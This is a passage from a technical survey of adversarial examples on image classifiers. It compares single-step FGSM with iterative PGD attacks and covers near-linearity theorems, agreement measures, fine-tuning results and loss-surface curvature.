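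The step length needed to flip the output's sign is about 1, but it varies between networks. With ReLU units, the output is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the gradient's length is also about 0.71. Under a linear approximation, a step of length 0.67 flips the sign for half of all random networks, and a step of length 1.96, or 3.5% of the input's length at d = 3,072, flips it for 95%. The theorem therefore allows a step length that grows with √log(1/p), where p is the permitted probability of failure.

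All of this assumes that the gradient at the clean input still describes the network at the end of the step, and this is where the proof needs near-linearity. Choose the step so that the straight-line approximation predicts a change of η in the output. The actual change is the average slope along the path times the distance, so

$$|\text{actual change} - \eta| \le |\eta| \max_{v} \frac{\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert},$$

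where v ranges over all displacements no longer than the step. If the output is 0.8, the predicted change is −1 and the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length, the output ends between −0.3 and −0.1. If the gradient can change by 30%, the output may end as high as 0.1, and the proof fails.

A longer step leaves more room for error in the straight-line approximation. If the attacker steps twice as far as the approximation requires, the output's sign still flips as long as the gradient changes by less than half its length. Bubeck and colleagues chose a step whose predicted change is at least ten times the original output and showed that the gradient changes by at most a tenth over that distance.

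With a smooth activation function, the gradient changes slowly because each hidden unit adds curvature only along its own weight vector. These vectors point in many different directions and their contributions have random signs, so the curvature in even the worst direction is only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. A step of length r changes the gradient by at most about r/√d, which is negligible when r is far below √d.

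Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks numerically, using 10,000 network-input pairs for each size. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a gradient step changed the sign of the output every time. The necessary step size barely depended on the number of inputs or units. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although the deeper ones had to be larger before every attempt succeeded.

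### More layers, wider layers and other activations

The two-layer theorem limits the width k. With a smooth activation function, k must grow more slowly than exponentially in d. With ReLU units, it must be at least about d log² d and well below exp(d^0.24).

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. The result requires the narrowest layer, counting the input, to be at least as wide as a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The perturbation's relative length is still proportional to 1/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. The proof splits the change in the gradient into one term per layer and bounds how much the units that switch on or off in each layer contribute. After a narrow layer, all later layers depend on a low-dimensional signal, so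 the proof has fewer possible signals to control.

Small steps stop working on random networks that are deep enough. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random network with at least d³ layers of suitable width, where d is the input dimension, is, with probability at least 90%, almost constant over all inputs of the same length. Each random ReLU layer makes the representations of different inputs more alike. For two perpendicular inputs, the expected cosine between their representations rises from 0 to 0.32 after one wide layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Eventually every input gives nearly the same output, so no small step can change its sign. For d = 3,072, however, d³ is about 29 billion layers, so this limit does not directly apply to practical networks.

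Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. Their theorem requires only that the depth is fixed and that the width of every layer grows without limit as d grows. It also covers almost any continuous activation function whose derivative doesn't grow too fast. But they proved near-linearity only along the gradient direction, not throughout a neighbourhood of the input. They separated the part of the random weights that determines the gradient from the rest, which remains random, then calculated how the output changes along the step.

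| Result | Activation | Width | Depth | Where the network is nearly linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth | Less than exponential in d | Two layers | In every direction |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | Between about d log² d and exp(d^0.24) | Two layers | In every direction |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | Fixed | In every direction |
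| Montanari and Wu | Almost any | All widths grow, with no upper limit | Fixed | Along the gradient |

These theorems use the l2 norm and a step along the gradient itself, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. This difference matters little where the network is nearly linear in every direction. The gradient of a wide random network has approximately normal entries, so the sum of their absolute values is about 0.8√d times the gradient's length. A sign step therefore achieves about 80% of the change from a gradient step of the same l2 length, and a slightly longer sign step achieves the same change.

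### Three distance scales

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It stays exactly linear until a unit's input changes sign, which switches the unit on or off and makes the gradient jump. Bubeck and colleagues distinguished microscopic, mesoscopic and macroscopic distances from an input. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) adopted the same scales and defined the mesoscopic one as the typical distance to the nearest adversarial example.

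The table gives the scales for steps in a random direction on a random two-layer ReLU network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units. The calculation uses the fact that rotating the input by an angle θ switches, on average, a fraction θ/π of the units on or off.

| Scale | Length of the step | Units that switch | Change in the gradient, relative to its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopic | Below 0.02 | Usually none or one | Zero until a unit switches |
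| Mesoscopic | 1 | About 57 | About 11% |
| Macroscopic | 55 | About 2,500 | About 71% |

An adversarial perturbation moves the input across many of the network's linear pieces, but the gradient hardly changes because each unit that switches contributes so little to it. Over much larger distances, so many units switch that the original gradient is a poor guide.

This distinction answers part of an objection to the linearity hypothesis. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear pieces of a network, and concluded that the hypothesis rests on a false assumption. The finding rules out exact linearity over the whole step, but a single step only needs the gradient to change little in total. The same experiments also found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions, which is harder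 to dismiss. Tests with random steps can therefore make a trained network look more linear than it is along the path of an attack. Melamed and colleagues saw the same contrast in 2024 on two adversarially trained classifiers, where the gradient changed very little along random steps and more along adversarial ones.

### From a successful step to the worst perturbation

The theorems guarantee that one step changes the sign of the output, but not that it is the most harmful perturbation of that length. Near-linearity in every direction limits how much more harmful another perturbation could be. If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length within the l2 budget, the linear approximation's error is at most a tenth of the predicted change, so the single step achieves at least 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of the maximum change. Montanari and Wu's result gives no such guarantee because it doesn't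 establish how the network behaves away from the gradient direction.

Perturbations can also succeed without pointing the same way. Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof for ReLU networks would also work for a step along the sum of all the vectors aw, which doesn't depend on the input. In a wide network, this universal direction is about 45° from the gradient (a cosine of about 0.71), yet a constant step along it also flips the sign of the output.

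An adversarial example can exist without a single step being able to find it. In high dimensions, if a classifier gives each of two answers on a substantial share of a sphere, almost every point on the sphere lies close to the boundary between them. Adversarial examples then exist however curved the boundary is. Montanari and Wu point out that random networks become rougher with depth. They expect, but do not prove, that a single gradient step would be less likely to reach adversarial examples in a very deep network, even though these would still exist nearby if both answers were well represented.

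### Does training preserve near-linearity?

Random weights do not systematically favour any direction, and the proofs depend on this. Training adjusts all the weights together to fit the data, so contributions that cancelled in a random network may start to add up. Bartlett and colleagues left open in 2021 whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

Melamed and colleagues proved a limited version for trained two-layer networks. They assumed that the training inputs lie in a linear subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space, that gradient descent trains only the first layer, and that the activation function is smooth with a slope that never falls below a positive constant. The activation condition excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows a smoothed version with a small slope on the negative side. Under these assumptions, moving an input perpendicular to the subspace barely changes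 the gradient's perpendicular component.

This is because gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of the training inputs. Those inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular component of the weights keeps its random starting value. The theorem therefore shows that near-linearity persists in directions where training does not change the weights. Earlier work had shown that adversarial perturbations exist in those directions, so the result is relevant to attacks. However, it gives no guarantee for directions in which training changes the weights. Adversarial training is a particular concern because it changes the loss around each image in response to the attack, and training on FGSM can end in catastrophic overfitting.

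Some practical evidence comes from MALT, an attack that Melamed and colleagues built on the assumption of near-linearity. A targeted attack must first choose which wrong class to aim for. For a linear classifier, the nearest wrong class is the one with the smallest ratio, where the ratio is its score gap to the correct class divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. A class that trails by 3 points but gains 3 points per unit of distance is closer than one that trails by 2 and gains 1. MALT computes this ratio at the clean image for the 100 highest-scoring classes and attacks the nine with the smallest ratios.

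On nine adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and usually on a few more. The MALT paper reports that it used about a fifth as many forward and backward passes. The gradients at the clean image therefore helped predict which class an attack could reach at the edge of the budget. But MALT used them only to choose the class. It then ran up to 100 iterations of a version of PGD to find each perturbation, so its success doesn't show that one step would have been enough.

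## How closely do the two agree on trained networks, and how is agreement measured?

On image classifiers trained without perturbations, one large step causes far fewer errors than an iterative attack with the same budget. On networks trained with PGD, the two attacks cause nearly the same number of errors at small budgets, and the gap widens as the budget grows. The apparent size of the gap depends on the measure used.

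| Measure | What it compares | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation cosine | Directions of the final FGSM and PGD perturbations | One run of each attack |
| Loss ratio | FGSM loss divided by PGD loss | The same, plus a forward pass on each perturbed image |
| Robust-accuracy ratio | Accuracy under PGD divided by accuracy under FGSM | The same, over enough images for a stable percentage |
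| Gradient cosine | Input gradients at two points | Two gradients |

If PGD starts at the clean image, its first gradient is also the FGSM gradient, so running both FGSM and PGD-K for the first three measures takes K gradients in total. With PGD-10, that is ten gradients, while a gradient cosine takes two.

### Reading a cosine between perturbations

Two full-budget perturbations with a cosine of c push a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the values the same way, by the earlier formula c = 2p − 1. Two random sign vectors agree on about half of entries, so their cosine is close to 0. Its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.018 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input. A cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is more than five standard deviations above chance, even though the perturbations agree on only 55% of the values.

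The 1/√d rule assumes that the entries are independent, but entries for neighbouring pixels and colour channels are often correlated. If all three channels of each pixel always had the same sign in both perturbations, a CIFAR-10 image would have only 1,024 independent entries, and the standard deviation would rise to 0.031.

*ZeroGrad* (2021) reports the share of perturbation entries whose signs differed between FGSM and PGD-10 while a network trained on FGSM. The share was 17.58% one epoch before catastrophic overfitting and 48.53% one epoch after. If every entry used the full budget, these shares would correspond to cosines of 0.65 and 0.03, which means the two attacks lost almost all agreement in direction. Both shares are averages over an epoch, so a cosine of 0.65 could mean moderate agreement on every image, or near-perfect agreement on some and very little on others.

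PGD can also leave some pixel values short of the edge of the budget, and then the (1 + c)/2 rule fails. Suppose PGD returns a fifth of the values to their starting point and pushes the rest to the same edge as FGSM. The cosine is √0.8, or about 0.89, so the rule gives 95% agreement, although only 80% of the values moved the same way.

### Comparing losses and accuracies

The loss ratio is hard to interpret because cross-entropy has no upper limit. If FGSM lowers the true class's probability to 1% and PGD lowers it to one in a billion, the losses are 4.6 and 20.7, a ratio of 0.22, even though both attacks have caused an error.

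The ratio can also overstate the agreement, because both losses include the loss on the clean image. Suppose the clean loss is 1.0, and FGSM raises it to 2.0 and PGD to 2.2. The ratio is 0.91, but FGSM's increase is only 83% of PGD's. This matters most for adversarially trained networks, which tend to make more errors on clean images. Subtracting the clean loss from both losses before taking the ratio solves the problem.

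The robust-accuracy ratio is 0 whenever PGD fools a network on every image, whether FGSM leaves 3% or 43% of the images correctly classified. The difference between the two accuracies in percentage points is more informative in such cases.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, measured the Euclidean distance between the network's raw class scores for the FGSM image and for an image from an iterative attack. A small distance means that the network gives the two images similar scores, even if the perturbations point in different directions.

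### Standard and iteratively trained networks

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), Gomes tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against FGSM and 25-step PGD. The table gives the percentage of images each network still classified correctly.

| Training | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Standard ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 43.0 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
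| Standard WideResNet-28, 100 epochs | 28.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| PGD training at 16/255 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 23.0 |

These figures are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so differences of two or three points mean little. The standard and PGD-trained networks differ by much more than that. If FGSM were the only test, the standard ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs would look more robust at 8/255 than either PGD-trained network, but PGD fooled it on every image.

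Longer standard training also seems to have made the single-step attack less effective. Accuracy under FGSM was 3% for the network trained for 20 epochs and 43% for the one trained for 100, while accuracy under PGD was zero for both. This compares only two networks, so the size of the change may not be typical.

More recently, Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of the same architecture, on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at 8/255, then attacked it at five budgets.

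| Test budget | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 70.87 | 70.50 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 5/255 | 64.14 | 63.10 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 9/255 | 50.86 | 45.94 | 4.92 | 0.90 |
| 13/255 | 40.66 | 30.32 | 10.34 | 0.75 |
| 17/255 | 31.47 | 16.96 | 14.51 | 0.54 |

FGSM is a good substitute for PGD on this network at 3/255 and a poor one at 17/255. A network trained with TRADES gave almost the same results at 9/255, with 50.60% under FGSM and 45.87% under PGD.

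FGSM and PGD can agree closely even when both miss adversarial examples that a stronger attack finds. In Gomes's tests, one published defence scored 66.5% under both attacks at 8/255, but only 58.5% under AutoAttack.

Accuracy changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary, so it can miss differences in loss between the two attacks. Plotting the average loss after each attack against the perturbation budget shows these differences. On a smooth loss, the two curves are almost guaranteed to agree at very small budgets, so the useful measurement is the budget at which they separate.

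Vivek and Babu drew these curves for a WideResNet during PGD training on CIFAR-10. The average FGSM and PGD losses were close after both 4,000 and 60,000 training iterations, and the distance between the class scores stayed relatively small throughout. In the trained network, the FGSM loss rose steadily with the budget. When they trained the same architecture with FGSM instead, the losses were close after 4,000 iterations but far apart after 60,000, and the distance between the scores began to grow around iteration 8,000. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the close match under PGD training to the loss's small curvature along the FGSM direction.

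Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that it rose quickly and stayed high on standard networks, but rose much less on properly defended ones. A single step therefore considerably reduces a standard network's accuracy, though the network still correctly classifies many images that it would misclassify under an iterative attack.

Recent measurements on standard-trained models are scarce. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports nearly overlapping results for FGSM and PGD, but one of its models is a logistic regression, for which theory predicts exact agreement. That model's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 0.8643 under both attacks at a budget of 0.1 and 0.7580 at 0.3. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published the cosine between final FGSM and PGD perturbations on a standard-trained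 deep image classifier.

### Fine-tuned transformers

Zhao and Bagchi tested whether FGSM can replace PGD when a network is already robust. They took two transformers adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, and fine-tuned each on five smaller image datasets, using either FGSM or PGD-7 to generate the training perturbations.

The comparison covered four fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while linear probing changes only the final classification layer. BitFit changes the bias terms and the final layer, and Adapter trains small added layers along with the final layer.

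On Swin, FGSM fine-tuning lost an average of 0.39 points of robust accuracy at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, measured with PGD-10, and took about a quarter of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher, respectively. At 8/255, the loss of robust accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 2.73 points over the 20 combinations of dataset and fine-tuning method. At 4/255, FGSM gave higher robust accuracy in four of the 20. On ViT, the average loss of robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.85 points.

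Zhao and Bagchi also ran the stronger AutoAttack on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. At 8/255, Swin's average scores on Stanford Dogs were 25.9% after FGSM fine-tuning and 26.4% after PGD fine-tuning. On Oxford Flowers, they were 41.1% and 41.5%, respectively.

The methods' results differ more at larger perturbation budgets. The table shows the best PGD-10 accuracy Swin reached during fine-tuning on Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 object categories. Each network was tested at the same budget used to train it.

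| Budget | Full, PGD (%) | Full, FGSM (%) | Linear probing, PGD (%) | Linear probing, FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 72.21 | 72.61 | 80.17 | 80.17 |
| 4/255 | 64.52 | 63.64 | 71.41 | 71.30 |
| 8/255 | 50.42 | 50.13 | 53.43 | 52.30 |
| 12/255 | 40.90 | 37.67 | – | – |
| 16/255 | 34.45 | 24.45 | 31.07 | 27.23 |
| 24/255 | 2.94 | 9.10 | 17.84 | 11.94 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 10.88 | 5.01 |

Full fine-tuning with FGSM first shows catastrophic overfitting at a perturbation size of 12/255. Its best result at that size is only 3.23 points below PGD's, because it comes before the collapse. At 16/255 the gap is ten points. At 24/255 full fine-tuning also fails with PGD, so the single step is not the only cause of failure.

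Linear probing with FGSM never collapsed, even at 32/255. BitFit stayed stable up to 16/255 and Adapter up to 12/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that changing fewer weights limits how far the network's features can change, and so keeps training away from the solutions that cause collapse.

At 32/255, linear probing with FGSM reached less than half the robust accuracy of linear probing with PGD. Since no collapse had occurred, Zhao and Bagchi attribute the gap to FGSM's weaker perturbations. They compared FGSM with PGD-7 on the linearly probed networks and found that perturbation cosine, loss ratio and accuracy ratio fell as the budget grew, although the perturbations were still very similar at 4/255 and 8/255. They used a separate network for each budget, so the trend also reflects differences between the final layers, but the layers below were the same in every network.

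Two common remedies for catastrophic overfitting brought no benefit at 8/255. Averaged over the four fine-tuning methods on Caltech256, plain FGSM reached 53.68% robust accuracy. Adding a random start gave 53.28%, and adding a penalty that keeps gradients aligned gave 53.68% but took 51% more time.

FGSM also worked in a two-stage procedure that trains the final layer first and then the whole network. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, using FGSM in both stages gave 35.34% in 182 minutes, and using PGD in both gave 36.56% in 749 minutes. Using FGSM in the first stage and PGD in the second gave the highest figure, 37.35%, in 466 minutes.

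These results apply to networks that were robust before fine-tuning began. For comparison, Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on FGSM at 8/255, and its PGD-10 accuracy ended near zero. That network differs from the transformers in both architecture and pre-training, so the comparison alone cannot separate their effects, although earlier studies had also found collapse in transformers trained from scratch. The experiments do not show whether FGSM fine-tuning would be stable after standard pre-training.

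### Comparing gradients instead of perturbations

PertAlign, a measure that Teymourian and colleagues introduced in 2026, does not require an iterative attack. It is the cosine between the gradient that the attacker uses and the gradient at the perturbed image:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x J(x'),\; \nabla_x J(x' + \alpha v)\big).$$

x′ is the image after a random start, v is the attack direction, usually the sign of the gradient at x′, and α is the step size. During single-step training, the measure takes almost no extra computation. The program already computes the first gradient to make the perturbation, and it gets the second by extending the backward pass for the weight update by one layer, to the pixels. Teymourian and colleagues use PertAlign as an early warning of catastrophic overfitting.

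For a short step, PertAlign follows the earlier formula for the turn of the gradient, in which only the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient counts. A short calculation shows why. Let g be the gradient and H the Hessian at x′. After a small step αv, the gradient is approximately

$$g' \approx g + \alpha Hv.$$

Now split Hv into a part along g and a part u perpendicular to it:

$$Hv = kg + u, \qquad k = \frac{g \cdot Hv}{\lVert g \rVert^2}, \qquad u \cdot g = 0.$$

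The new gradient is then (1 + αk)g + αu. The first term changes the gradient's length and the second turns it. As long as 1 + αk is positive, the angle φ between the old and new gradients satisfies

$$\tan \varphi = \frac{\alpha \lVert u \rVert}{(1 + \alpha k)\lVert g \rVert}.$$

For a small step, 1 + αk is close to 1, so φ is about α‖u‖/‖g‖. Since cos φ is about 1 − φ²/2 for a small angle,

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \frac{\lVert u \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

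On a two-class linear classifier with logistic loss, the gradient changes in length but never in direction, so PertAlign is exactly 1 however sharply the loss curves. This value correctly predicts that single-step FGSM and multi-step PGD agree on such a classifier. But a high PertAlign does not show that the loss is linear.

The approximation can fail at the step sizes that attackers use. The table shows the approximation applied to the earlier example, L = 3a + 1.2b − 2ab, with a full FGSM step from the origin and no random start.

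| Step and budget | Gradient after the step | PertAlign | Approximation | Same FGSM and PGD perturbation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.8, 1.0) | 0.999 | 0.999 | Yes |
| 0.5 | (2.0, 0.2) | 0.961 | 0.985 | Yes |
| 1 | (1.0, −0.8) | 0.493 | 0.941 | No |

At a step of 1, the gradient's component along its old direction has shrunk to a fifth of its original length, so the same sideways change turns the gradient much further than the formula predicts. The approximation is accurate only if the change αHv is small compared with g, which may not hold on a sharply curved loss even at a step of 8/255.

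In the middle row, PertAlign is below 1 even though the perturbations are identical, because the gradient turned without any entry changing sign. In high dimensions, some signs usually change. If the entries of two gradients behave like correlated normal variables, a gradient cosine of c means that a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π of the signs agree. For c = 0.9, 86% of the signs agree and the cosine between the sign vectors is only 0.71, so gradient cosines and perturbation cosines are not directly comparable.

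GradAlign, an older measure from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point in the box. Teymourian and colleagues found that it often gives higher values than PertAlign. Their explanation is that the loss tends to curve more along adversarial directions than along random ones. Part of the difference may also come from distance, since uniform noise in the box is typically only 0.58 times as long as a full FGSM step. By the formula above, the shorter distance would cut the misalignment to a third even if the loss curved equally in all directions.

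Teymourian and colleagues also suggest that a single step could approximate the whole attack if consecutive PGD gradients are well aligned. This is reasonable when the step between the two gradients covers the full budget, but with short steps, small turns can add up. If consecutive gradients in a PGD-10 run are 10° apart, their cosine similarity is 0.985, but the tenth gradient is perpendicular to the first if all the turns are in the same direction. On the standard-trained model in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), consecutive gradients were only moderately aligned at the start of the attack and became less aligned as it went on.

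## What in the loss surface drives the two apart?

FGSM and PGD give different perturbations when the input gradient changes direction enough between the original input and the edge of the perturbation budget. Curvature that changes only the gradient's length doesn't affect agreement. Most published measures of curvature combine changes in direction and length, so a high value doesn't by itself mean that the two methods will differ.

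### Stretching and turning

In the earlier split Hv = kg + u, the part kg changes the gradient's length and the perpendicular part u turns it. PGD discards the gradient's length at every step, whether it takes signs or normalises, so a change in length alone does not alter its path.

A shrinking gradient can make the two attacks differ if it passes zero and reverses, because the loss then has a peak along the path. FGSM steps over the peak, while PGD goes back and forth near it.

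### Curvature from the softmax

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the logits (the class scores before the softmax) are z = Jx + b, where the matrix J has one row per class. The loss is still curved, because it applies a softmax and a logarithm to the logits. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − e, where p lists the class probabilities and e has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The input gradient is therefore Jᵀ(p − e). Only p changes as the image moves within the piece, and its derivative with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, so

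$$H = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J.$$

In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) derived this matrix and showed that it has no negative eigenvalues and that its rank is at most the number of classes. The limit is actually one lower, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. On CIFAR-10, at most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues can be nonzero.

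Without negative eigenvalues, the slope along a straight line never falls, so FGSM cannot step over a peak within a single piece. It can still move to the wrong corner, because the gradient may change direction.

To see when it turns, let wₖ be row k of J minus the true class's row. This is the direction in which wrong class k gains fastest on the true class. Let qₖ be class k's share of the total probability on wrong classes, and let w̄ be the average of the wₖ weighted by these shares. Then

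$$g = (1 - p_y)\,\bar w, \qquad H = (1 - p_y)\big(C + p_y\, \bar w \bar w^{\top}\big), \qquad C = \sum_{k \ne y} q_k (w_k - \bar w)(w_k - \bar w)^{\top}.$$

The term w̄w̄ᵀ maps every vector to a multiple of the gradient, so it can change only the gradient's length. Any change in direction comes from C, which measures how much the wrong classes' directions differ. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so C is zero and the gradient keeps its direction however sharply the loss curves. With more classes, C is small if one wrong class has nearly all the probability assigned to wrong classes, or if all the likely wrong classes have similar directions.

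For example, take two pixels and three classes. The true class has a probability of 90%, A has 8% and B has 2%, with w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (5, −1). The gradient is (0.18, 0.06), so FGSM raises both pixels. For each unit that both pixels rise, A's logit gains 2 relative to the true class's logit, and B's gains 4. B becomes more likely than A once both pixels have risen by 0.69, and the second gradient entry then turns negative. With ε = 1, FGSM ends at (1, 1) with a loss of 1.05. PGD with small steps, and enough of them, ends at (1, −1) with a loss of 2.31.

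The factor 1 − p_y multiplies both the gradient and the Hessian, so it cancels and doesn't affect how far the gradient turns. If the true class started at 99.9% and A and B kept their ratio of four to one, the gradient would be a hundredth as long and the eigenvalues would shrink by about the same factor, but B would still overtake A at 0.69. The two attacks can therefore disagree on a confidently classified image even when the eigenvalues are small.

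### Kinks and smooth activations

When the path crosses into another linear piece, J changes and the gradient jumps by ±βa, where a is the gradient of the switching ReLU unit's input with respect to the image, and β is the sensitivity of the loss to that unit's output. The jump changes the gradient's direction unless a is parallel to the gradient. This also happens in two-class networks, where the gradient's direction is constant only within a single piece.

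A jump can also lower the slope, so the loss can have peaks even though its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues where it exists. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a staircase function, which isn't convex although its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the steps.

Smooth activation functions replace each kink with a gradual bend. The logits then curve as well, which adds a second term to the Hessian:

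$$H = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J + \sum_k (p_k - e_k)\,\nabla^2_x z_k.$$

The second term can have negative eigenvalues. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit contributes curvature along its own weight vector, in proportion to the activation's second derivative at that unit's input.

A large second derivative doesn't necessarily mean that the gradient turns more over a whole attack. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, is log(1 + e^{αt})/α. Its second derivative peaks at α/4, but its slope rises from 0 to 1 whatever the value of α. A larger α squeezes that rise into a shorter interval. So if the perturbation carries a unit's input across the whole bend, the unit's slope changes about as much with a large α as with a small one.

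### Measuring curvature

The Hessian for one CIFAR-10 image has 9.4 million entries, and for a typical ImageNet input it has 22.7 billion. Researchers avoid computing it in full by using its product with a chosen vector z, which needs only two gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x J(x + hz) - \nabla_x J(x)}{h}.$$

The distance h determines what this measures. When h is very small, the two points usually lie in the same linear piece, so the difference captures the softmax's curvature but misses the kinks. When h is close to the length of an attack, the difference includes the jumps an attacker would meet. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) uses a finite h for this reason. Yao and colleagues instead computed exact Hessian-vector products by backpropagating a second time.

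Power iteration finds the leading eigenvalue from such products. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it to unit length. The component along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue grows fastest, so the vector converges to that direction. Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with standard normal entries gives the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which summarises all of them in one number. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead derives an upper limit on a network's curvature from limits for its layers.

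None of these quantities separates changes in the gradient's length from changes in its direction. Isolating the change in direction requires removing the part of Hz that lies along the gradient and dividing the rest by the gradient's length. Cosine measures such as PertAlign do this automatically.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss surface. They took ResNet-18 classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. The examples came from DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. Starting from trained networks helped isolate the effect of the adversarial examples.

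They then computed the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 random test images. In the original networks, only a few eigenvalues were large, and these fell sharply after the extra training. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly under four attacks with a budget of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
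| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

The gap between FGSM and PGD-20 shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this a direct consequence of the lower curvature.

They also compared the gradient's direction with the leading eigenvector. The average absolute cosine was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, while two random directions would give about 0.02. If the gradient lies exactly along an eigenvector, moving the image in that direction doesn't turn the gradient, so the higher cosine looks like evidence of less turning.

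A rough calculation shows that the better alignment did not reduce the turning. Suppose the leading eigenvalue ν accounts for all the curvature and the attacker takes a short l2 step along the gradient. If c is the cosine between the gradient and the leading eigenvector, the gradient changes per unit of distance by νc² along its own direction and νc√(1 − c²) sideways. These are 0.18ν and 0.39ν at c = 0.43, and 0.81ν and 0.39ν at c = 0.90. For a given ν, the gradient therefore stretches more at the higher cosine but its sideways change is the same. On this estimate, any reduction in turning must have come from the fall in ν relative to the gradient's length.

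### Why curvature lowers robustness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also proved a link between curvature and the smallest perturbation that fools a two-class classifier, assuming that the loss is quadratic near the image. Suppose the loss must rise by Δ to cause an error, and the leading eigenvalue is ν. A perturbation of l2 length r can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖r + νr²/2. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for r gives a lower limit on the length of the smallest successful perturbation r*:

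$$\lVert r^* \rVert_2 \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu\Delta}{\lVert g \rVert^2}} - 1\right).$$

Moving along the leading eigenvector gives an upper limit of the same form, with the gradient's component along that eigenvector replacing ‖g‖. When ‖g‖ and Δ are both 1, a loss with no curvature (ν = 0) requires a perturbation of length 1. At ν = 4, the required length is between 0.50 and 0.52 if the cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector is 0.90, and between 0.50 and 0.61 if it is 0.43.

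Both limits fall as the curvature rises and as the gradient gets longer. A steep loss is therefore easy to attack even if it has no curvature, which is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. The theorem's measure of curvature includes changes in the gradient's length as well as its direction. Within one linear piece of a two-class ReLU network, only the length changes. This curvature makes the network less robust but doesn't separate FGSM from PGD.

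### Penalising curvature directly

To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training them on adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L_r = \lVert \nabla_x J(x + hz) - \nabla_x J(x) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))}{\lVert \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x)) \rVert_2}.$$

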